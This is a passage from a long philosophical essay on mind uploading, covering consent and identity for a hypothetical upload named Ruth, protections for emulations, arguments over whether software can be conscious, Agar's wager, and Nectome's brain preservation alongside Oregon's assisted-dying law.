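Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a patient with dementia who seems content but who once asked not to be kept alive in that state. Ronald Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should prevail, because they expressed her values for her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser thought doctors should consider the patient's current interests. Uploading strengthens Dresser's side, because the upload may be a different person from the volunteer who signed the directive, and nobody can authorise another person's death by signing a directive.

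If the upload were in constant distress, Ruth's instruction to delete it would be good evidence of what it would want. If it enjoyed her daughter's visits, the representative should ignore the instruction. The representative shouldn't work for the clinic or stand to inherit Ruth's house when the upload is gone.

### Three uploads disagree

The clinic might have started three uploads from the same scan to guard against faults. A month later, two want to continue with the research and one wants to leave. If Rothblatt is right that they are all one person, Ruth is undecided. But an undecided person can think it over and decide, while three uploads can only argue with one another as three people would. Research rules give every participant a separate right to withdraw, so the two who want to stay can't outvote the third.

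Decisions about the scan itself are harder, because the uploads share it. Suppose two of them want the clinic to start a fourth, and the third objects because the newcomer would know all her secrets. Giving each upload a veto seems safest, because refusing to start a fourth usually does little harm to the three who exist, whereas starting one can't be undone without ending a life. But the veto should cover only new copies, or one upload could stop another from getting repairs. Ruth could write these rules into her form as a starting point, although the uploads should be free to change them together. The clinic could avoid nearly all of these problems by starting only one upload.

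### What institutions would have to guarantee

The upload's rights would depend on the people who control its computer. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. The upload needs electricity and people to leave its memories alone, and at first it depends on a single clinic for both. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so the upload would be less vulnerable if it had more suppliers or if the clinic had less discretion.

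Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar. The child will probably have a decent life, but she will carry an implant that lets Balthasar alter her personality or kill her at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept in a world where everybody always acts justly, but he must refuse in a world of sadists. The implant is the same in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that whether people may create emulations depends largely on what others can be expected to do with such power. He therefore treats vulnerability as mainly a matter of institutional design.

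This is convincing for Ruth, because her upload might run for a century and the kind doctor who started it will retire long before then. But if the institutions don't exist, individual ethics still matters, because someone at the clinic has to refuse to go ahead. Rothblatt predicts that the first mindclones will arise with little or no formal protection, because regulators will think of them as "just code". Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for oversight to be in place before anyone needs it. If Rothblatt's prediction comes true, the clinic shouldn't start the upload, even if Ruth has signed a consent form.

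Chomanski doubts that the obvious institutions would work. Special interests could capture a licensing system for people who make emulations. Several studies found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research participants. Sandberg proposes giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption. Chomanski replies that someone would have to enforce these protections, and the enforcers would be no more trustworthy than the scientists.

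He prefers competition, in which emulations would earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or move to whichever country treated them best in return for their taxes. He adds that if uploading preserves identity, people could hire an agency before their scan.

Chomanski's criticism of review boards is weaker than he suggests, because a lack of evidence that they work isn't evidence that they don't. Imperfect people would also run the protection agencies. Competition helps only an upload that can earn, complain and leave, and a damaged upload could probably do none of these. Chomanski sees the same difficulty with emulated animals and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, which might work for damaged uploads too. A healthy upload could also be trapped, since a host with access to its software could edit it to be satisfied with its service.

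So even a competitive system would need some public guarantees. Inspectors would have to be able to examine the upload without its host's permission, and the upload would have to be able to talk privately to an advocate whom the host didn't pay. The upload would need a legal right to move to another host, and the old host would have to be legally required to erase its copy afterwards. Ruth could put money in trust to pay for the computer, but a court would have to recognise the upload, or somebody acting for it, as entitled to the money.

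The first upload would be the least able to rely on competition between hosts for protection. Perhaps only one computer in the world could run it, and the clinic would own that computer, so the upload would have nowhere else to go. Later uploads might be able to choose between hosts, but Ruth's would have only the protections that the law had established before the clinic switched it on.

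## A machine that feels nothing: harmless to build, fatal to move into

If computers cannot be conscious, nobody wrongs an emulation by starting, testing or deleting it, because it has no experiences and nothing matters to it. The machine might still endanger or fool people. But a woman who lets a clinic take her brain apart to upload her mind dies, even if the program answers to her name afterwards. If computers can be conscious, the upload may continue her life, but the objections about suffering and mistreatment then apply too.

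Ruth, the dying teacher who volunteered for the first upload, therefore has to judge how likely it is that software can feel anything, and how likely that would need to be for the scan to be worthwhile.

### Reasons to think software feels nothing

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) retells the best-known argument, which comes from fellow philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People pass in slips of paper covered in Chinese writing, which looks like squiggles to him, and a rule book in English tells him which squiggles to send back. His replies are so good that the people outside think the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, because it also just manipulates symbols by rules. He rejects strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program would really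 think, and accepts only weak AI, the view that computers can simulate thinking, just as they can simulate a volcano without erupting.

An emulation follows rules about neurons instead of rules about conversation, but Searle thinks this makes no difference. He denies that water pipes would be conscious if they reproduced the brain's organisation. Shores (2011) explains in *Misbehaving Machines* that Searle thinks consciousness arises from the interactions of neurons, much as a rock's solidity arises from the interactions of its molecules. On this view, a computer model of a brain isn't conscious, just as a computer model of a rock isn't solid.

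Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, the theory links consciousness to how far a system integrates information, measured by Φ (phi). Φ depends on how the system's physical parts affect one another. A neuron in a brain acts directly on thousands of others, but emulated neurons in an ordinary computer are numbers in memory, which don't act on each other. The processor reads a few of them, calculates, and writes the results back, using the same circuits it would use for a spreadsheet. Supporters of the theory therefore expect the computer to integrate very little information, even while it runs a perfect model of a brain that integrates a great deal. They would think consciousness more likely in a machine with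 a physical component for each neuron and physical connections like the brain's. The theory is controversial, partly because it implies that some very simple grids of logic gates would be conscious.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough. *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes his reason for doubting that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is. Engineers designed computers so that the same software could run on different machines. Evolution had no reason to build that separation into brains, and maintaining it would have taken energy. This weakens the comparison between minds and software, though a process can be closely tied to one material and still be reproducible in another. Seth allows that artificial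 consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. An emulation is about as brain-like as software can be, but it doesn't grow, heal or need to eat.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, is sceptical about emulation and the immortality it might offer, and ends by supporting a biological theory of consciousness. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that two of the paper's three main claims are true but long known and the third is false. A former student of Mandelbaum's then commented on Overcoming Bias that Hanson had misread the third claim. According to the student, that claim starts from phenomenal overflow, the idea that people experience more than they can report. Someone who glimpses a grid of twelve letters may seem to see all of them but can usually name only four or five. If overflow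 is real, the argument goes, experience cannot depend on the connectome alone.

That inference is shaky, because activity that never leads to a report is still brain activity. Even if the inference is right, an emulation is supposed to capture how neurons behave as well as how they connect. The student adds that, according to Mandelbaum, the likes and dislikes that motivate people require the right experiences. If so, an upload that felt nothing might also want nothing, which Ruth's daughter would probably notice.

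Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), which began as a talk at the Medical University of Vienna, puts the chance that uploading will ever make people immortal at "basically zero". It argues that the idea rests on an abstraction fallacy, mistaking the map for the territory. Scientists describe brain activity in terms of symbols and rules, and believers in uploading treat that description as the mind itself. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks a stored brain scan is conscious. But the states of a running emulation cause one another, which the parts of a map don't. A simulated calculator really adds, although a simulated storm gets nobody wet, and the disagreement is about which of these consciousness is more like. The paper also objects that no experiment could test the view that minds are computations. If that is true, no experiment could refute the view either, which makes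 such a low probability hard to justify.

### Swapping neurons for chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the opposite view, that a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, in enough detail to fix its behaviour, has the same qualia, whatever it is made of. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts: how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. His argument that such a system would at least be conscious goes like this.

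1. Assume the opposite, that a silicon robot could have exactly the organisation of a conscious man's brain and feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the man into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. His organisation and behaviour would stay the same throughout.
3. Because the man is conscious and the robot isn't, his consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.
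4. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron would then wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. It is unlikely to fade, because a rational man who was paying attention would then be badly wrong about his own experience.
6. So the robot is probably conscious after all.

To show what fading would involve, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through the replacements and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that Joe could be so wrong about his own experience while his reasoning works perfectly. Some blind people insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired.

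Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to tell his doctors, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could be having this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle can hardly attribute the thought to the chips.

In a second thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon circuit next to a small part of the brain, with a switch to alternate between them. If silicon made experiences different, flipping the switch might change the patient's experience from red to blue and back while the patient watched and noticed nothing. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima claim that this argument relies on equivocation. Chalmers once considered it better than the fading argument, but Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist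 the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument.

Some critics doubt that surgeons could make the replacements even in principle. Mogensen cites two philosophers, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argue that the laws of nature may prevent anything but brain cells from having a brain's organisation. The Flux essay traces the replacement argument to the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. It points out that neurons are much messier than planks, which have definite shapes and separate cleanly. Chalmers can reply that his principle only covers systems that share a brain's organisation. That protects the principle but doesn't help Ruth, because if her emulation can't match her brain's organisation, the principle gives her no reason to think it conscious.

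Mogensen grants the replacements but thinks consciousness could end without fading or suddenly vanishing. He suggests that "conscious" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Perhaps an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity. Halfway through, there would be no fact about whether Joe still has his original vivid experience. He would definitely have no other experience, so he would never see a tepid pink. By the end, he would definitely feel nothing. Mogensen admits that his assumptions are controversial, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny that consciousness has borderline cases. In the working-paper version, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024), he concludes that people should become less confident that systems made of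 very different materials can be conscious. That seems right, though he shows only that the argument doesn't rule out a biological theory, and gives little reason to believe one.

Ned Block, another philosopher Mogensen discusses, thinks something is wrong with Joe. Joe's introspection gives him false answers about his experience, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers says Joe is fine because his organisation is normal, but that assumes organisation is all that matters. A sceptic can also ask why anyone should trust Joe's reports if nobody trusts the robot's, since the same processing produces both.

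Even if the argument works, it ends with a brain-like network of chips, but Ruth's clinic is offering her a program. Chalmers tries to close this gap by imagining tiny people who do the neurons' jobs. Fewer and fewer people do the work, keeping written records of what each neuron is doing, until one person does everything, as in Searle's room. Chalmers thinks the system has experiences if the causal organisation survives, even among marks on paper. A supporter of integrated information theory would disagree, because the physical parts no longer affect one another as neurons do. Ruth has better grounds for hope if the clinic builds her the network of chips.

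She should probably also ask that it run at normal speed. Chalmers admits that surgeons couldn't swap in a circuit that ran much faster than the brain around it, though he thinks it would be odd if speed alone changed what someone felt. Agar is less sure. He points out that the brain's fastest work, such as judging the path of a tennis ball, is unconscious, and wonders whether consciousness has a speed limit.

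### Asking the patient

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a procedure that seems to let the patient check for herself. As Shores describes it, she stays awake while a computer models a thin layer of neurons at the surface of her brain and then takes over that layer's work. If she feels no change, the surgeons remove the layer for good and move on to the next.

Her answers would be very weak evidence, because if the computer sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the missing layer did, she will report no change whether or not her experience is shrinking. Chalmers says much the same about his switch, since he already knows he would report a constant red. He thinks the result would still be hard to dispute, but a result everyone can predict is hardly evidence for either side.

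Agar gives the example of an implant that takes over arithmetic. Someone with the implant who works out five times five by repeated addition might be aware of reaching 10, then 15, then 20, but she couldn't tell whether the implant was thinking or just sending results to the part of her that still thought. If Searle is right, Agar says, gradual replacement would wear away her powers of thought as Alzheimer's disease does. She might never notice what she had lost, whereas an Alzheimer's patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she forgets probably knows that she is being helped.

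Finished uploads would be no easier to test for consciousness. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects them to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same behaviour from a machine that felt nothing.

### Agar's wager

Since nobody can settle the question beforehand, Agar treats uploading as a bet, modelled on Blaise Pascal's wager about believing in God. Someone who uploads gets a longer and more powerful life if Kurzweil is right about computers but dies if Searle is, while someone who refuses goes on living either way. Agar thinks that even a person who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse, because a 20 per cent chance of death is too high. In one passage he seems to require even less, only that Searle's chance of being right is not zero.

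*Searle's Wager* (Levy, 2011) objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would forbid far too much. According to IEET, Levy's examples include crossing the road and having the brain implants that Agar himself accepts. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to cause death than Agar recognises. According to John Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Agar's reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), accepts that the size of the risk matters. But Agar still thinks the risk is large enough. He says that when people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right.

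Agar also asks readers to imagine an all-knowing being who offers them a bet on physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. They win a small sum of money if it is true and die if it is false. He is fairly sure that physicalism is true but wouldn't take the bet. Danaher complains that this just restates the wager. It also makes refusal too easy, because the prize is a little money, while Ruth's prize would be years of life.

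Agar's point about physicalism is more useful for estimating the odds. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of physicalism, and puts the chance that computers can be conscious at 85 per cent if physicalism is true and 30 per cent if it is false. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 80 per cent. Danaher warns that someone reasoning this way can make almost anything look improbable by stringing together enough doubtful claims. Five steps that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of only 59 per cent.

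IEET presents the wager as a comparison of expected values, like the earlier break-even sum for Ruth. The person gives up *B* good years for a chance *p* that the upload is conscious, in which case it would have *U* good years, so uploading breaks even when *p* = *B*/*U*. The figures below are invented and assume that a conscious upload works properly and continues the person's life.

| Person | Good years given up | Good years if the upload is conscious | Break-even chance | Expected gain if *p* is 10% | Expected gain if *p* is 80% |
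|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying, with six months left | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | 9.5 years | 79.5 years |
| Dying, with a one in five chance of a cure that adds 20 years | 4.5 | 100 | 4.5% | 5.5 years | 75.5 years |
| Healthy, with 40 years left | 40 | 100 | 40% | −30 years | 40 years |
| Healthy, with access to radical life extension | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | −890 years | −120 years |

At 80 per cent, Agar's advice to refuse is right only for the person with a thousand years ahead of her. He has her in mind because he expects medicine to extend life enormously before anyone can upload. He grants that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, but gives more weight to the case where life extension comes first. Danaher points out that the order in which people expected the technologies to arrive makes no difference to a patient who has access to only one of them.

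Agar also argues that the extra benefits of uploading would matter less than they seem. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected winnings are the same. According to IEET, Levy replies that this depends on what someone already has. A millionaire may find another million dull, and people who already live for centuries may find more centuries in a body dull too. Agar thinks people deciding beforehand cannot adopt the outlook of the minds they might become. He adds that a hugely enhanced parent might stop caring about her children, though a faithful emulation at normal speed would presumably care as much as she did before.

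Caution about large gambles raises the thresholds for everyone. If the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, the break-even chance rises to about 7 per cent for the patient with six months left and no hope of a cure, and to 63 per cent for the healthy person with 40 years left. Doubts about identity and technical failure also raise the thresholds. If a conscious upload has only a one in four chance of working and being the same person, the original thresholds quadruple. The dying patient's threshold is then 2 per cent, and the healthy person should refuse even if she is certain that computers can be conscious.

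The debate over Chalmers's argument therefore matters most to people with a lot to lose. By the thresholds in the table, someone whose estimate falls from 60 to 30 per cent after reading Mogensen should change her mind about uploading if she has 40 healthy years left, but not if she has six months.

### Whose mistake is worse

People who run a machine that might be conscious usually do less harm by assuming that it is, which is why Metzinger and others urge them to err on that side. Bradley and Saad list mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration as one of two dangers that AI developers should avoid. A laboratory that wrongly assumes its emulated mice are conscious only wastes some effort, but a healthy woman who makes the same mistake about a machine she is moving into dies.

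The same estimate of the chance that a machine is conscious can support both kinds of caution. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should spare the machine pointless simulated injuries and should also refuse to give up 40 good years to enter it. The case against uploading is much weaker for a dying patient, who would risk only her last six months and might gain a hundred years.

Before the scan, the clinic's staff should keep reminding Ruth that her upload may feel nothing. After it, they should treat the upload as though it may feel everything she did, because doubting that it feels can no longer save her and might hurt the upload if it does.

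But treating existing uploads well could mislead patients who are deciding whether to upload. If uploads have visitors, lawyers and legal rights, a patient may take this as evidence that they are conscious, although people granted these things only as a precaution. Agar expects some people to upload even if it is irrational, and every popular upload would help persuade others. A law that protects uploads should therefore state that it does not settle whether they are conscious, and should forbid clinics from citing it to sell scans.

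Emulating mice and uploading Ruth also call for opposite kinds of hardware. If integrated information theory is right, a drug company that wants to emulate mice without hurting them should use an ordinary computer, but that would be the worst choice for Ruth. She needs the machine most likely to support consciousness, which is the kind Metzinger least wants anyone to build.

Ruth's clinic also can't excuse the suffering of failed copies by saying that software probably feels nothing, because the same doubt applies to the benefit it promises her. Suppose the failed copies would live through *S* bad years if software can be conscious. Someone who adds up good and bad years across different lives would calculate the project's expected value as *p*(*U* − *S*) − *B*. If the failed copies live through 114 bad years, the successful upload has 100 good ones and Ruth gives up six months, the expected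 value is negative for every value of *p*.

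## Brains preserved for later uploading

Ruth's clinic is imaginary, and Schons estimates that nobody will have a convincing human emulation before the late 2040s. A woman with her cancer today will die long before anyone can upload her. A few organisations offer to preserve her brain in the hope that somebody will eventually read out what it contains. She would have to agree now to a procedure whose last step nobody knows how to perform and strangers might carry out a century after her death.

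### Fixing a brain in place

Nectome, a company in Portland, Oregon, uses a method that its co-founder Aurelia Song developed with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. Traditional cryonics protects a body from ice by replacing much of its water with chemicals called cryoprotectants, then cools it to about −196°C. Song (2026) objects in *Less Dead* that these chemicals draw water out of the neurons and crush them. Nectome therefore first washes out the blood and pumps in an aldehyde, a chemical related to the formaldehyde that embalmers use, which binds neighbouring proteins together and holds the cells in place. It then adds cryoprotectant and puts the whole body in a freezer at −32°C. In 2018 Song won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's brain so that the connections between its neurons were still easy to trace.

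Nothing in a brain treated this way is alive. Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, wrote in reply to a question about Song's post that the chemical bonds are reversible in principle, but that bringing fixed organs back to life would probably take very advanced nanotechnology. Nectome takes no official position on how to revive its clients. Uploading needs only the information in the brain, so it could work on dead tissue.

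The procedure has to start within minutes of death. Once the heart stops, the cells lining the brain's finest blood vessels swell for lack of oxygen, clots form, and fluid can no longer get through. In *Nectome All That I Know*, Harms (2026), who visited the company and bought two discount cards from it, says he thinks most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off after 15 minutes. Song's limit is 12 minutes, so her team has to be in the next room when the client dies, and the client has to choose when to die.

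That is why Nectome works only with assisted dying. Compassion & Choices' *An Introduction to Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) explains that in Oregon a terminally ill, mentally capable adult may ask a doctor for a lethal drug and take it herself. She must have a prognosis of six months or less, according to the group's *MAID FAQs for Clinicians* (2026), and her death certificate will list her illness as the cause.

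There is little evidence that this works on people. One reader of Song's post summarised the company's latest paper as an experiment on five pigs, in which the first two attempts failed because a tube was misplaced and the other three succeeded. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, according to an article on Formosa Deportiva. Harms adds that the pigs were young and healthy and, as he understands it, did not die from the drugs that Oregon patients swallow, which can take hours to work. He sees a 45 per cent chance that full preservation will prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases. As of April 2026, Nectome had not yet preserved a human client.

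A scientist from Sparks Brain Preservation, a rival of Nectome, told Harms that Sparks could not yet reliably preserve the connections throughout a whole human brain, and that no organisation had met the standards for offering such a service. A competitor has a motive to say this about Nectome but little reason to understate its own abilities.

### The waiting list of 2018

Nectome's first plan was more drastic. According to Fortune (2018), the company planned to connect terminal patients to life support, anaesthetise them and pump embalming chemicals through the arteries in their necks while they were still alive. The founders described the process as "100% fatal". In MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, Song compared the experience to physician-assisted suicide. The article also reported that 25 people had joined a waiting list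 by paying refundable deposits of $10,000. One was the investor Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who assumed that his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

*MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) put the deposits at more than $200,000. A critic quoted by Fortune called revival "an abjectly false hope". Within weeks, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended a subcontract that had given the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory a share in Nectome's federally funded research (Live Science, *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company*). In a statement quoted by Startups Magazine (2023), MIT said that nobody knows whether any method can preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory and the mind, or whether anyone can recreate a person's consciousness.

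People objected both to killing clients and to selling them the hope of revival. Nectome has largely answered the first objection, since it now begins only after a nurse or doctor has declared the client dead. Its answer to the second is less convincing. Song admits that nobody can revive a preserved person, but says Nectome has evidence that its procedure preserves all the information revival would need. Nobody has emulated even a mouse, so nobody knows what that information is. An electron microscope can show that the synapses are still there, but not that anyone could recover a memory from them. But the aldehyde also holds almost all the proteins in place, which would give a future scanner much more information than a wiring diagram would.

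### What the customer is buying

In 2026 Nectome set its price at $250,000, with early sales at $100,000. Until the end of April it also sold a $20,000 card that took 10 per cent off the price immediately and another 9 per cent for each year the buyer waited, making preservation free after ten years. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists prices of $45,000 for preserving a brain and $100,000 for a whole body.

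A Nectome customer gets the right to name one person, herself or anyone else, for the company to preserve. In *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal's brain preserved*, a New Scientist article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Wróbel explains that clients must donate their brains and bodies for research, although the company intends to keep them indefinitely. It plans to hand each body to a separate nonprofit with money for storage. Neither the nonprofit nor its fund existed when Song answered questions in March 2026.

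So the client is paying for a chemical treatment, a place in a freezer and a record of her wishes. Someone from Nectome wrote in reply to a commenter on Harms's post that the price also includes a revival budget, but nobody can say what an upload will cost.

Nectome asks clients whether it may let somebody upload them destructively, perhaps only after a hundred years, or only once a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. Waiting for a thousand others is a sensible precaution against pain or madness, though if every client insisted on it, none of them would ever wake up. It also wouldn't show that the uploads were the original people, since new people with copied memories would report being just as content. One respondent to the survey in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading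 would still be enthusiastic.

### Whether it would be her

Suppose that Nectome preserves Ruth, and that in 2130 technicians cut her brain into sections, scan them and start an upload. If the upload is conscious, which is far from certain, is it Ruth?

On a psychological view of personal identity, a person survives if someone later has enough of her memories, intentions and character, and has them because she did. The upload would meet this condition, and the century in frozen storage would matter no more than a night under anaesthetic.

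On a bodily view, Ruth is a living organism, or at least a particular living brain, and she ends when the technicians slice up her brain. She would do better to wait for a repair. *Practitioner forecasts* describes a speculative repair in which tiny machines take a preserved body apart molecule by molecule. They could then build a new body to the same pattern, or store the original molecules in a "filing cabinet" and put each one back. Using the originals would probably be slower and more expensive. Someone who thinks she is her body has a reason to pay for that, but a psychological theorist would consider it a waste of money.

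The psychological view faces a problem if the technicians start two uploads. Both have Ruth's memories for the same reason, so neither has a better claim to be her. But if both were Ruth, they would be the same person, and that can't be right, because one could be in pain while the other felt fine. Many psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if she has a single continuer. Oddly, under that rule, whether the upload in Portland is Ruth would depend on whether somebody in Norway had secretly started another one.

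Defenders of branching identity would say that both uploads continue Ruth's life, but they disagree about whether anyone may delete one. *Practitioner forecasts* cites Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley for the view that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one is a death. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth thinks identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

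### Parfit's teletransporter

Derek Parfit used a thought experiment similar to mind uploading to argue that people worry too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines stepping into a scanner on Earth that records the state of every cell while destroying his brain and body. A machine on Mars then builds a replica out of new matter, and the replica remembers pressing the button. People disagree about whether he would have traveled to Mars or died.

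In a later version, the scanner leaves him alive, and he can talk to the replica on Mars. Then he learns that the scan has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica offers to look after his family. Most people feel that he will not survive as the replica, even though it is as good a copy as in the earlier version.

Parfit's reply depends on a different case, in which surgeons can transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and either half would carry his memories and character. If only one half survives, he has survived. If both do, he can't be identical to both patients, and there is no reason to pick one, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. But it would be absurd to consider this as bad as death, since the only difference is that the second transplant also succeeded. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity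 and connectedness, not identity, and that a person can have these with more than one successor. The man with the damaged heart should therefore think his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival.

The argument is strong against the view that identity is what matters, but weaker in favour of the scanner, because the transplant moves living brain tissue to the new body and the scanner moves only information. Parfit thought any reliable cause of the continuity would be enough. But someone could agree that identity isn't what matters and still hold that what matters requires some of the original brain to keep working, so Ruth has to decide that question separately.

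| View | One upload from Ruth's brain | Two uploads | Her own molecules put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, single continuer only | Ruth survives | She does not | She survives |
| Bodily | She died | She died | She may survive |
| Branching | She survives | She survives as both | She survives |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives twice | What matters survives |

### Why slow replacement feels safer

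Many people who would refuse to be uploaded by a brain scan are less troubled by having their neurons gradually replaced with artificial ones. The person stays awake, and there are never two candidates for being her. If she survives the replacement of the first neuron, and each later change is just as small, it is hard to say when she could have died.

Scanning and copying leaves a gap between the original brain and the upload. Unlike slow replacement, it also invites comparison with a case in which the original survives. Chalmers describes the pessimist as arguing that if a scan left Ruth unharmed, the upload would be someone else, and it is hard to see how killing her would make that person Ruth. Someone who thinks a person survives through psychological continuity, provided there is only one continuer, has to say that killing her would make the upload Ruth.

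The contrast may be less deep than it seems. Many small changes can add up to a large one, and surgeons could speed up the replacement from a year to an hour to a second, until it looked much like a destructive scan. If speed makes no difference, either both procedures preserve her or neither does. The surgeons could also save the neurons they removed and reassemble them, as Thomas Hobbes imagined for the old planks of Theseus's ship. There would then be two candidates for being Ruth, one made of chips and one made of her own cells.

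Nectome's clients cannot choose slow replacement unless somebody first revives their brains. Technicians could replace a preserved brain's neurons one by one, but there would be no ongoing activity for the new parts to join. For anyone who thinks survival depends on an unbroken process, preservation rules out the most promising way to survive uploading.

### What practitioners, doctors and the public think

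People who work in body preservation are mostly optimistic about uploading. Between April and June 2025, Andrew McKenzie and colleagues, including Wróbel, sent an online questionnaire to 46 practitioners and received 22 replies. In *Practitioner forecasts*, they report asking respondents what they thought of an ideal emulation as a means of revival for themselves or for someone they knew who had signed up.

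| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect it would be revival | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards revival | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect it would not be | 4 (18%) |

Survey respondents put the chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 at 62 per cent on average, against 53 per cent for molecular nanotechnology and 23 per cent for more conventional cell repair. They chose this field and, according to the survey report, are probably more hopeful than other scientists. Philosophers are less sure about survival. In a poll by David Bourget and Chalmers, cited in the same report, 40.1 per cent regarded the teletransporter as death and 35.2 per cent as survival.

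Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and colleagues surveyed more than 300 physicians in the United States. According to Formosa Deportiva, over a quarter found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could enable revival. The physicians' median estimate of the chance that the process, under the right conditions, could retain enough neural information was 25.5 per cent. That estimate does not address whether an upload would be the same person.

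*What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), by the Helsinki psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, reports four studies in which a total of 952 participants read about a scientist transferring his mind to a computer. People with stronger sexual disgust and more concern for purity condemned the transfer more, and people who knew more science fiction condemned it less. *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), also by Laakasuo's group, links approval to Machiavellian personality traits. These results may help to predict who will object to uploading, but they give no reason to think the objectors are right or wrong, because neither disgust nor familiarity with science fiction is evidence about personal identity.

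### Choosing the day

It is already hard to consent to a trial of uploading, and a Nectome client also has to consent to the timing of her death. If she would have chosen assisted dying anyway, preservation costs her only money. But if she would have lived another two months, she is giving those up for a chance of waking as an upload.

The chance needn't be large for this to make sense. Two months is one sixth of a year, so she breaks even with about a 0.8 per cent chance of 20 good years. Suppose she starts with the doctors' 25.5 per cent and gives even odds to each of four further conditions: that the procedure and storage go well, that somebody eventually uploads her, that the upload is conscious, and that it is her. Her chance is then 1.6 per cent. Those even odds are guesses, and if two of them were one in five instead, she would fall well below the threshold. This calculation also leaves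 out what her daughter could have done with $250,000.

It matters more whether she understands that she may simply be dying. Harms lists the steps in Oregon: two doctors confirm the prognosis, she asks aloud and in writing, and she confirms the request at least fifteen days after first making it. None of these steps requires a doctor to discuss whether preservation works. Nectome holds its own interview about the risks, but it gets paid if she goes ahead, and it may supply a list of doctors who are comfortable with the company. Someone with no connection to Nectome should ask her whether she would still take the drug that day if she knew nobody would ever revive her. There is little to worry about if she says yes. If she says no, she can still consent, but only after someone with no financial interest in her decision has told her how weak the evidence is that preservation works.

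The law also excludes some of the people with the most reason to hurry. Someone with Alzheimer's disease loses memories for years before doctors expect her to die within six months, and by then she usually can't make the request.

### Waking among strangers

Harms estimates that Nectome will set aside about $30,000 for each client. Storage costs about $300 a year, so the money would last indefinitely if it earned a little over 1 per cent above inflation. The company looks less secure, because Harms guesses that it had about $750,000 at the start of 2026 and was spending at least $1 million a year.

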